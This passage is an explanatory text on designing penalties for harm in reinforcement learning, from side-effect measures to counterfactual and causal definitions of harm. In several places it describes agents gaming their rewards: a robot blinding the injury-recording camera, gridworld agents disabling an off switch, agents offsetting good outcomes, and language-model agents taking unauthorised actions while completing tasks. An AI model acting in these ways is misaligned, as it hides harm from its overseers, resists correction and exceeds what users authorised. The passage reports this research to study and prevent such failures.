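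The penalty can also stop deterring the robot if the designer counts injured people instead of injuries. The robot then loses 5 points once for the bystander, no matter how many times they are hit. Since the cyclist is going to hurt the bystander anyway, the robot loses nothing more by hurting them too. Pushing through returns 3, more than any other option in the table. The penalty would have to exceed 8 before locking the door and going round became the better choice.

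*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) calls it interference when an agent tries to stop other people's actions or natural events only because they would lower its score. In racing, the penalty for any collision had a milder effect: GT Sophy kept out of the way of drivers who might hit it.

### Undoing good work

A designer can stop interference by comparing the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot then loses no points for the cyclist's collision, because it would have happened anyway. But if the designer penalises every difference from that baseline, the robot also loses points for the good it does.

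Suppose the parcel contains medicine and the recipient starts to recover after the delivery. The episode continues for 20 more steps, and the robot loses 1 point for each step in which the recipient is better off than they would have been without the medicine. If the robot takes the medicine back, it loses 2 points in all.

| Choice | Return |
|---|---|
| Deliver the medicine and leave it there | 4 − 20 = −16 |
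| Deliver the medicine and take it back | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Stay on the dock | 0 |

The best policy is to collect the delivery reward and then remove the medicine. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, which means that an agent undoes an effect of its own work to return the world to the baseline.

Penalizing only changes for the worse avoids this problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) defines its penalty this way. However, the designer then needs a way to tell better from worse, which a penalty on all change was supposed to make unnecessary.

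### Unrecorded injuries

The robot loses points for an injury only if its reward function receives a record of it. Suppose the record comes from a corridor camera that detects falls, and the robot can turn the camera to the wall in one step. It can then push through for a return of 7, compared with 4 for going round. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because no penalty applies to an unrecorded injury.

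Gaps in the record matter even if the robot can't touch the camera. If the camera records only one injury in ten, the expected penalty for pushing is $c/10$, so the threshold rises from 4 to 40. If the camera misses everything at one end of the corridor, the robot has a reason to push people there. A designer can partly solve this problem by counting a missing picture as an injury. With a penalty of 5, turning the camera away and pushing then returns 2, which is less than the detour returns. However, the robot also loses points when the camera breaks down by itself.

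Recent tests of language-model agents show how much an ordinary record of success can leave out, even without tampering. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with what the user had authorised. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs. In 12.8% of those successful runs, they also did something unauthorised, such as sending one of two emails that fitted the request without asking which one the user meant. Excluding ambiguous requests, the figure was 4.1%. A check on the goal alone would have passed all these runs. The stricter check records unauthorised actions, but it doesn't measure whether they harmed anyone. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, calls a finished task with unintended damage a "harmful success" and warns that the success may keep users from noticing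 the damage.

### Late and rare harms

An outcome penalty arrives only when the harm occurs. Discounting makes a late penalty count for less, as earlier sections showed, and delay also makes it harder to learn from. If the robot leaves a door open and an injury is discovered 500 steps later, the robot has to work out which of 500 actions to change.

If harm is rare, the robot may never incur the penalty in training and so learn nothing from it. Suppose a shortcut saves 4 steps and injures someone once in 10,000 trips. By the threshold formula, the penalty has to exceed 40,000. If the robot takes the shortcut 5,000 times in training, there is a 61% chance that nobody gets hurt. The robot then learns that the shortcut is better, even if the penalty is set at 40 million. If someone does get hurt, the robot receives a penalty of more than 40,000 among thousands of gains of 4, and it may learn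 to avoid far more than the shortcut.

One remedy is to predict the harm and penalize the agent early. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) trains an additional network to estimate how likely a violation is from the present state and how soon it would come. The penalty grows with that estimate, so the agent can be penalized in a state that is still safe. The paper includes a proof that when future harm is large, the total of these early penalties is also large, up to a fixed factor. But a network that learns from experience needs some violations to learn from, so this method helps more with harm that comes late than with harm that never occurs in training.

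### Penalising unnecessary change

An outcome penalty still needs a list of harms. It is usually shorter than a list of harmful acts, but a designer can forget things. Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers tried to do without a list by penalising unnecessary changes of any kind. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

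where $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The task reward decides which changes are worth making. An agent that crosses a room gains little by walking through a vase, so the penalty outweighs the gain. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

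Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small gridworlds. In the Sushi gridworld, the agent walks to a goal while a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent can take the dish off the belt without losing any time, but it shouldn't. In the Vase gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. It should then leave the vase alone. The table gives the agent's behaviour under their main measure of deviation, with discounting.

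| Baseline | State used for comparison | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Takes the customer's dish | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase |

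With the starting state as the baseline, the customer eating the meal counts as an irreversible change, so the agent can avoid the penalty by stopping the customer from eating. With the inaction baseline, the comparison is with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The vase would have broken, so the agent loses points at every step until it does. With stepwise inaction, the agent loses points for moving the vase only once, when it earns its reward, and has no reason to undo the move later.

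Stepwise inaction can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and when it eventually breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, so the agent isn't penalised. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing further, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, and penalise the difference between the two futures.

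### Relative reachability

The second design choice is how to measure deviation. Krakovna and colleagues start with the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, written $R(x; y)$, which is the highest expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$ that any policy can achieve. Here $N$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Without discounting, $R$ is 1 if the agent can be sure of eventually getting from $x$ to $y$, and 0 if it can't get there at all.

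The simplest measure is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum at the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

$$\text{deviation} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\{0,\; R(b; y) - R(x; y)\}$$

Here $x$ is the actual state, $b$ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all $n$ states $y$. The penalty is the average amount by which the agent has made states harder to reach than they would be from the baseline.

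A room with two vases, each either intact or broken, has four states if we ignore everything else. From the state with both intact, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. After breaking both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4, or 0.75. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

The formula also implies that each additional broken vase adds less to the penalty. With more vases, breaking $k$ of them gives a penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$, so the first adds 0.5 and the tenth only about 0.001. That may be tolerable for vases, but if the same measure were used to protect people, hurting a tenth person would add almost nothing to the agent's penalty.

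A third gridworld, called Box, tests whether the measure is sensitive to the size of a side effect. The agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it stays for good, or to the side, which takes slightly longer. The agent can't restore the starting state after either move. It always chose the corner under the simpler measure, but under relative reachability it pushed the box to the side with every baseline.

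These results show what each design encourages under good conditions. The researchers gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if an agent did nothing, and used a performance score hidden from the agents to pick the best of eight values of $\beta$ for each penalty. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when inaction is dangerous. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a car on a winding road would crash if its agent did nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent loses no points for spilling it. In a further test, agents with the inaction baseline disabled an off switch if the penalty covered only lost options. They left it alone if the penalty covered every change, but that version also discourages improvements.

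### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave this approach a firmer basis in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Their agent therefore earns an extra reward for each possible future task that it leaves achievable.

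On its own, this reward encourages interference, because once a customer eats the sushi, the agent can't do any future task that involves it. The 2020 paper defines an agent as having an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the extra reward remains. The agent in the cyclist example has this incentive, because without the task reward and step costs, doing nothing returns −5 and locking the door returns 0.

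The solution is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed the baseline policy. In a world without chance, the reward for future task $i$ is proportional to

$$\gamma^{\max(n_i,\, n'_i)}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's actual state and $n'_i$ the number from the baseline state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a task that would take 5 steps from the baseline is worth at most 0.59, and the agent gains nothing by making it easier than that. If the customer eats the sushi under the baseline, tasks with the sushi are worth 0 whatever the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance.

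In the gridworlds, an exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects. A neural-network approximation, which larger worlds would require, was less reliable. It took the sushi in 5% of episodes, compared with 64% without the baseline. In a puzzle with three boxes, it left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck per episode, while an agent without the extra reward left all three stuck.

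The 2020 paper also argues against the stepwise baseline that the 2018 paper had favoured. For example, an agent has to open the door to leave a house and go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses points for opening the door, but the broken vase then counts as the default outcome, so the agent has no further reason to close the door. A baseline that runs from the start of the episode, when the door was shut, gives the agent a reason to close it.

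But closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both reverse an effect of the agent's own earlier action and bring the world closer to what it would have been. People want the agent to do only the first, because it saves a vase while the second destroys one. A measure based only on distance from a baseline cannot distinguish them.

### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

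$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\, Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \,\big|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The hope is that an action which leaves many arbitrary goals as achievable as before will also leave people's real goals achievable.

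*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent moves among them and earns reward for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which can collapse after one careless step. Damaging them does not affect the reward, but a separate score records the damage.

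Turner and colleagues used just one auxiliary reward, which a neural network generated from 100,000 steps of random exploration. The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Damage to green patterns, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
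| Build patterns while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

So an almost arbitrary goal partly protected patterns that nobody had told the agent about. Turner and colleagues were surprised that one auxiliary reward worked so well, and that four or eight didn't work better. They suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve at once. When they raised $\lambda$ well above its usual value, the agent stopped moving.

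A separate experiment gives a less favourable picture. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article on the website of a company that makes tools for tracking experiments, describes SafeLife agents trained with side-effect penalties of many sizes. It combines the results into one score:

$$75 \times \text{reward} + 25 \times \Big(1 - \frac{\text{steps}}{1000}\Big) - 200 \times \text{side effects}$$

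On the task of building patterns while new cells appear, every agent in the sweep scored below 0, which is the score for doing nothing for 1,000 steps. Some did moderately well on reward and others on safety, but none did so on both. On the removal task, the size of the penalty made little difference up to about 0.35. Above that, the agents soon stopped doing the task, and the damage fell only after their performance had. On a navigation task, the agents never learned to walk through sturdy patterns instead of fragile ones, whatever the penalty.

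The two sets of results are consistent because Turner and colleagues compared AUP with a destructive agent, while the sweep compares agents with an idle one. An agent can do 39% of the usual damage and still do more harm than its work is worth. The result also depends on how the score weights reward and side effects. If both are fractions between 0 and 1, an agent that causes side effects of 0.5 can't score above 0 however well it builds.

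Without a penalty, more training doesn't solve the problem of side effects. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh trained unpenalised SafeLife agents for 5, 10 and 30 million steps. One type of agent raised its average reward from 0.27 to 0.50 of the maximum, while its side-effect score went from 0.23 to 0.25. A better-performing type improved a little on both measures, but its side-effect score stopped falling after 10 million steps.

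These methods are now mainly a source of ideas for later ones. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that AUP needs values for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and gives no guarantee about how often violations occur. Their system replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. It raises $\lambda$ after a violation and lowers it after safe actions, which keeps the long-run rate of violations near the user's target.

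### Which changes people mind

General penalties measure how much has changed, but people care about what has changed and for whom. Suppose the robot in the corridor can permanently injure a bystander or permanently damage a curtain. By the same calculation as for the two vases, each harm gives a relative reachability penalty of 0.5.

SafeLife's damage score has the same limitation. Burden and colleagues note that an agent that makes green cells multiply can get a worse score than one that destroys them all. They write that which is worse depends on what the cells represent and on one's moral philosophy. Balogh adds that both future-task rewards and AUP protect the agent's own options, which aren't the same as those of the person it affects. Protecting one person's options isn't enough either. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an assistant that expands its user's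 control over events can reduce a bystander's.

A newer test, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues' *HarvestBench* (2026), distinguishes harm to animals from damage to objects. Language models drive harvesting tractors, and when something blocks the way, they can drive over it or swerve. Swerving usually uses 2 units of fuel. Hitting a rock uses 10, while hitting a hay bale or an animal uses none. All nine models avoided almost every rock. When the instructions said that the crew's morality counted towards its score, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over every bale but only 18% of the animals. GPT-5.6 Sol spared nearly all of both, and its stated reason for sparing the bales was to avoid damaging them. A count of dead animals alone would not have shown this difference in how the two models treated bales.

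When the instructions didn't mention morality, the six reasoning models with comparable results drove over at least 84% of the animals. When Brazilek and colleagues told two models that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, both drove over fewer than 1%. The experiment used instructions rather than training rewards, but the results suggest that naming the harm can greatly reduce it.

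Krakovna and colleagues defend general penalties by arguing that hand-written ones are usually incomplete, and that more capable agents will be better at finding the gaps. Turner and colleagues add that a general penalty doesn't need to identify what people value, as long as it keeps the agent from destroying those things before the designers can correct the reward. To make harm to people count more than damage to curtains, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states or future tasks more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback.

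Putting weights on single states helps only a little, because tearing the curtain rules out the state people normally value most, in which the bystander is unhurt and the curtain is intact. As long as the designer gives an intact curtain at least as much weight as a torn one, the penalty for injuring the bystander can be at most twice the penalty for tearing the curtain. To make it a thousand times larger, the designer has to give a large weight to a goal such as "the bystander is unhurt", whatever the state of the curtain. That is close to an ordinary penalty for injuries. The general penalty is then most useful as an addition with a smaller weight, to cover harms that the designer forgot to list.

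## Penalties only for harm the agent causes

With an outcome penalty of 5, the corridor robot locked out the cyclist who was about to hit the bystander. Under a cause-based penalty, it loses points only for injuries it causes.

| Choice | Return before the penalty | Injuries the robot causes | Return with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Go round | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lock the cyclist out and push through | 4 | 1 | −1 |
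| Lock the cyclist out and go round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot goes around at any penalty above 4. It never locks the door, however large the penalty, so it doesn't protect the bystander from the cyclist.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Philosophers discuss this asymmetry as the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Philippa Foot, whose 1967 essay introduced the trolley problem, argued that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. On her view, a doctor with a scarce drug may use it to save five patients and let a sixth die, but may not kill the sixth for organs that would save the five, even though five people live and one dies in both cases. Utilitarians often treat causing harm and failing to prevent it as equally wrong.

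James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. He compared two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other goes in meaning to do the same, finds that the child has slipped and is already drowning, and watches. Rachels thought the two men equally bad. Defenders of the distinction can answer that the shared motive is so bad that it hides a difference which shows up in other cases.

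A cause-based penalty with a do-nothing baseline gives no weight to harm the agent allows. Foot made the weaker claim that allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it. Most people who accept that distinction would still condemn someone who let a child drown to keep their shoes dry.

### Trolley gridworlds

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* turns the trolley problem into a small gridworld. A trolley moves one square to the right at each step, towards $X$ people on the track. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits whoever is there. In one version, two people stand on the side track, and the agent can also push a large man in front of the trolley, which stops the trolley but harms him.

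Ecoffet and Lehman gave each act two rewards. The outcome-based reward subtracts 1 for each person harmed. The rule-based reward counts only harm that the agent causes, and it penalizes pushing a man in front of a trolley more than switching the trolley to another track.

| Act | Outcome-based reward | Rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Switch to the track with two people | −2 | −1 |
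| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Under the outcome-based reward, the agent pushes the man whenever $X$ is above 1, but under the rule-based reward it does nothing, even if $X$ is a million. The agent never chooses the switch under either reward.

The rule-based reward penalizes pushing more heavily than a count of caused harm would, since a count would give −1 for pushing one man and −2 for hitting two people. The extra weight reflects the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means to an end as worse than harming them as a side effect. Pushing works only because the man's body stops the trolley, whereas switching would work just as well if the side track were empty.

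A designer who is unsure which reward is right can add them together. Let $p$ be the weight on the outcome-based reward and $1 - p$ the weight on the rule-based one. The three acts then score

$$\text{push: } 3p - 4 \qquad \text{switch: } -1 - p \qquad \text{nothing: } -pX$$

Switching beats pushing when $p$ is below 0.75, and it beats doing nothing when $p$ is above $1/(X-1)$. With equal weights and five people on the track, switching scores −1.5 and the other two acts score −2.5 each, so the agent switches, which it would not do under either reward alone. With equal weights, the agent does nothing when $X$ is below 3, switches when $X$ is above 3, and never pushes.

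This compromise depends on the scale of each reward. Multiplying the rule-based reward by ten leaves its ranking of the acts unchanged, but with equal weights the agent now switches only if $X$ is above 12. No fact about ethics determines how many people must be harmed to equal one broken rule, so the designer's choice of scale determines how many people the agent will let the trolley hit rather than switch.

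The scale of the rule-based reward determines how many allowed harms the agent treats as equal to one caused harm. In the classic version of the problem, with one person on the side track and no large man, the rule-based reward gives −1 for switching. At equal weights, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for a harm it causes and 0.5 for a harm it allows, so it sacrifices one person to save more than two. Multiplying the rule-based reward by ten raises the penalty for a caused harm to 5.5, so the agent switches only if more than eleven people are on the main track. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in this version at both scales and found that the scale strongly affected the result.

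Variance voting removes the effect of a reward's scale by dividing its values by how widely they typically vary between the available acts. Multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies its spread by ten, so the result doesn't change. In the three-option problem, agents trained this way chose the switch, which was the compromise, when the two moral theories' weights were fairly close. An alternative method that gave each theory a budget of votes almost never produced the compromise, because the theory with more weight could always outvote the other in favour of its top-ranked act.

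Variance voting also has a flaw: adding an act that neither reward would ever select can change the agent's choice. When the researchers added a "doomsday" act to the classic version, worth −300 under the outcome-based reward and −10 under the rule-based one, agents did nothing in many cases where they had switched before. With $X = 5$, the doomsday act raises the spread of the outcome-based values from 2 to 140, so a difference of four people has almost no effect on the vote, while the spread of the rule-based values rises only from 0.5 to 4.5.

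### Counterfactual harm

The trolley rewards depended on someone working out by hand which harms the agent caused. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a formula for calculating this. Its first example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered without treatment.

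| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

An outcome penalty on deaths can't separate the treatments, since 20 patients die either way. Yet doctors prefer treatment 1, according to Richens and colleagues, because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. Their measure of harm captures this:

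$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $x$ the circumstances and $y$ the outcome. $U$ is the welfare of the person affected, so in the corridor it would be the bystander's welfare, not the robot's reward. The action is compared with a default action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. The probability is the chance, given what actually happened, that the default would have led to outcome $y^*$. The formula averages how much better off the person would have been under the default. Taking the maximum with zero counts cases where the person gained as zero, so they don't offset cases where the person lost.

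If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. A harm-averse agent maximises $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Any $\lambda$ above zero makes it prefer treatment 1. If only treatment 2 is available, the agent's score is $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ if it treats and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it treats as long as $\lambda$ is below 3. In effect, it gives each unit of harm the same weight as $1 + \lambda$ units of benefit, which is again an exchange rate between causing harm and failing to prevent it.

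Penalising only the harm an agent causes differs from penalising bad outcomes in general. In another example, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and large swings either way. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80 to her, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment, because the penalty counts the market's swings as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant that penalises only harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never cancels it. It makes the trade if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is above about 12, and below that it multiplies the investment by 20.

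### Why actual outcomes are not enough

An ordinary reward depends on the circumstances, the action and what actually happened. Richens and colleagues call any such objective factual and prove that none reliably avoids harm. They call an action strictly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected welfare and causes less expected harm. They show that for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a strictly harmful policy optimal, even if the agent retrains after the change. Maximising $U - \lambda h$ never makes a strictly harmful policy optimal when $\lambda$ is above zero.

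Suppose a designer knows that treatment 2 is the harmful one and subtracts a little extra from the reward whenever a patient dies after it. The agent correctly chooses treatment 1. Now suppose the treatments swap mechanisms, so that treatment 1 causes the allergic reactions. Eighty patients in 100 still survive either treatment, so the average reward for each is unchanged. The agent still chooses treatment 1, which now kills ten people who would have recovered. The general proof uses worlds like these, which have identical outcome statistics but different harms. A factual objective ranks the actions the same way in each world, so it must be wrong in one of them.

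The theorem assumes that welfare depends on outcomes to some degree and that, among the default and at least two other actions, no action's worst result is as good as another's best. It covers single decisions and assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. It shows that a harmful change exists, but not how likely one is. It matters only to someone who accepts the definition of harm. A utilitarian could reply that 20 patients die with or without the swap, so the agent has made no mistake.

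Calculating $h$ is harder than calculating an ordinary reward. Nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient, so even a perfect trial measures only survival rates. Out of every 100 patients treated, either treatment could be killing anywhere from 0 to 20 who would have recovered without it, and the survival rates would be the same. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the true figure is unknown. This is cautious, but it makes the two treatments look equally harmful. A simulator avoids the problem because it can replay an episode with the same chance events and a different action.

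Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn from recorded data by assuming the missing information. Their method subtracts a penalty proportional to the harm rate, the chance that a patient does worse than under a reference treatment. For normally distributed outcomes they estimate it as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r' - r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\rho\sigma\sigma'}}\right)$$

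where $r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen treatment, $r'$ and $\sigma'$ are those under the reference treatment, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. The data can't reveal $\rho$, the correlation between a patient's two possible outcomes. If the chosen treatment is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 24% for $\rho = 0$, 16% for $\rho = 0.5$ and 1% for $\rho = 0.9$.

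Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With an assumed correlation of $\rho = 0$, a penalty weight of 3 cut the estimated harm rate from 0.268 to 0.122, while the average outcome fell from 6.063 to 5.324. A weight of 7 cut the harm rate to 0.065 and the average outcome to 5.095. Harm also fell sharply under other assumed correlations. All these figures are estimates from recorded treatment choices, and nobody was treated under the new policies.

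Richens and colleagues also sketch a version for tasks with many steps, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda h$ from the reward at each step. The penalty compares the reward at that step with what the default action would have earned there. It can therefore miss harm that appears several steps later, as the simplest stepwise baselines for side effects did.

### When the harm would have happened anyway

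The first table in this discussion of causes depends on an unstated assumption. When the robot locks the cyclist out and then pushes through, the bystander suffers one injury, but the cyclist would have caused one if the robot had done nothing. If the injuries are equally bad, $h$ is 0 and the robot's return is 4, the same as for going round. If locking the door took 3 steps instead of 4, the return would be 5 and the robot would choose to injure the bystander, however large the penalty.

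Philosophers call it pre-emption when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake when nearby rebels are about to kill everyone there. The drone clearly harms the refugees, even though they would have died anyway.

In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, Herlau (2022) trained an agent on a dilemma of this kind. The agent gets a reward of 10 for camping at a safe site and 20 for camping at an unsafe one, because the unsafe site is easier to reach. A campfire at the unsafe site burns down the forest, which gives a reward of −100. But a pyromaniac will always burn down the forest eventually.

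| Choice | Camping reward | Forest fire | Return | Did the agent cause the fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't camp | 0 | −100 | −100 | No |
| Camp safely | 10 | −100 | −90 | No |
| Camp unsafely | 20 | −100 | −80 | Yes |

Under the ordinary reward, the best policy is to burn down the forest. The simple counterfactual measure doesn't help, because the forest would have burned without the agent.

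Herlau used a broader test from the theory of actual causation, which studies what caused a particular event. Under this test, an act is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some suitable change to the other facts. If the pyromaniac had stayed at home, the forest would have burned with the unsafe campfire and survived without it, so the campfire counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does the pyromaniac.

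The agent shouldn't lose points for the pyromaniac's conduct, so the method multiplies the fire penalty by a blame factor:

$$B = 1 - \frac{\text{expected steps until the event after this action}}{\text{longest expected delay the agent could have achieved}}$$

An action that brings an event forward from 100 steps away to 1 has a blame factor of 0.99. The agent learns these delays from experience. It arrived at a factor of 0.989 for its own unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. With those factors, unsafe camping returns about −79 and safe camping about 10.

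The ordinary learning agent settled on unsafe camping, with an average return of −80. The agent with the new method camped safely and averaged −90.008 on the original reward. When the agents' actions sometimes had no effect, their average returns were −82.3 and −90.6, respectively.

The safe camper gives up 10 points and saves no trees here, but its policy could still prevent harm elsewhere, because an agent can keep the same policy when its situation changes. If somebody moved both agents to a forest without a pyromaniac, the ordinary agent would burn the forest down and the safe camper would not.

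The experiment shows that the method can work on one very small problem. The designer had to supply the diagram of causes and the rules that connect it to events in the game. A penalty of more than 10 on unsafe camping would also have produced safe camping, but Herlau compared the method only with an agent that had no ethical component. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of the field, found that such comparisons were the norm and that few research teams used the same test.

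### Two rival definitions

Beckers and colleagues build actual causation into the definition of harm itself. They replace the default action with a default utility, the level of welfare that a person can reasonably expect. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

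To test for causation, they ask what would have happened under the alternative while holding some other facts as they actually were. In the corridor, we can hold fixed that the cyclist never hit the bystander. Without the push, the bystander would have been unhurt, so the robot caused the injury. If two fires start at the same moment, however, this version treats the pair as the cause and each fire as only part of it, while Herlau's version treats each fire as a cause in its own right.

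Richens and colleagues instead handle pre-emption by letting the designer leave out some of the ways an act affects a person. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, the designer can ignore that Alice's theft prevented Eve's. Bob then keeps his property in the hypothetical case where Alice doesn't rob him, so the formula counts her theft as harm.

Beckers and colleagues object that this approach has no rule for which routes to leave out, so a modeller can choose them to get a preferred answer. Richens and colleagues reply with two stories that have the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach him, shoots him to spare him the pain. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story, and many would say that she didn't in the second. If both judgements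 are right, somebody has to specify which effects matter, because no formula based only on causes and welfare levels can give both answers. This is a good argument against a single universal formula, but it also means that a designer must make a moral judgement before calculating harm.

The rival definition also gives results that seem wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that it can make treatment 1 harmful, because some patients who die after it would have lived with treatment 2. With the figures above, that is 16 patients in 100. Richens and colleagues would call treatment 1 less beneficial for those patients. Checking for actual causes also takes too long in large models. Beckers and colleagues expect models in practical cases to be small, but even a choice of drug dose has a continuous range of options.

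### Harm through other people's choices

An agent can hurt someone by changing what a third person does. Suppose the corridor robot rings a bell that makes a hurried colleague shove the bystander aside, and the robot then drives through. This takes 4 steps and gives a return of 6. If the penalty applies to every route from act to injury, a penalty of 5 reduces the return to 1, so the robot goes round instead.

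The designer might want to count indirect harm less, since the colleague also had a choice. Richens and colleagues mention this option, with a separate $\lambda$ for each causal route. But if the penalty for indirect injuries is only 1, ringing the bell returns 5 and becomes the best policy, so discounting indirect harm gives an agent a reason to act through others.

Counting every possible dependence causes the opposite problem. In another example from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sniper kills the soldier. The definition from Beckers and colleagues implies that the officer harmed him, because it lets us hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, and a rescue would then have succeeded.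 But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. An agent penalized in such cases might attempt rescues that can't work.

Some harms also don't show in the final outcome because another person repairs them. If Alice steals money from Bob and Eve replaces it out of pity, Bob ends up where he started. Richens and colleagues argue that the theft still harmed him. Their formula counts the theft as harm only if the designer leaves Eve's gift out of the comparison. If the penalty were based on Bob's final balance, an agent could steal from him without penalty whenever someone else replaced the money.

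### Disputes over the default

Suppose Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that she harmed him. If Alice works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, keeping them clearly harms him. The physical events are nearly the same in both cases, and only the default differs. Beckers and colleagues similarly argue that leaving no tip harms a waiter where everyone expects one, as in the United States, but not where nobody does.

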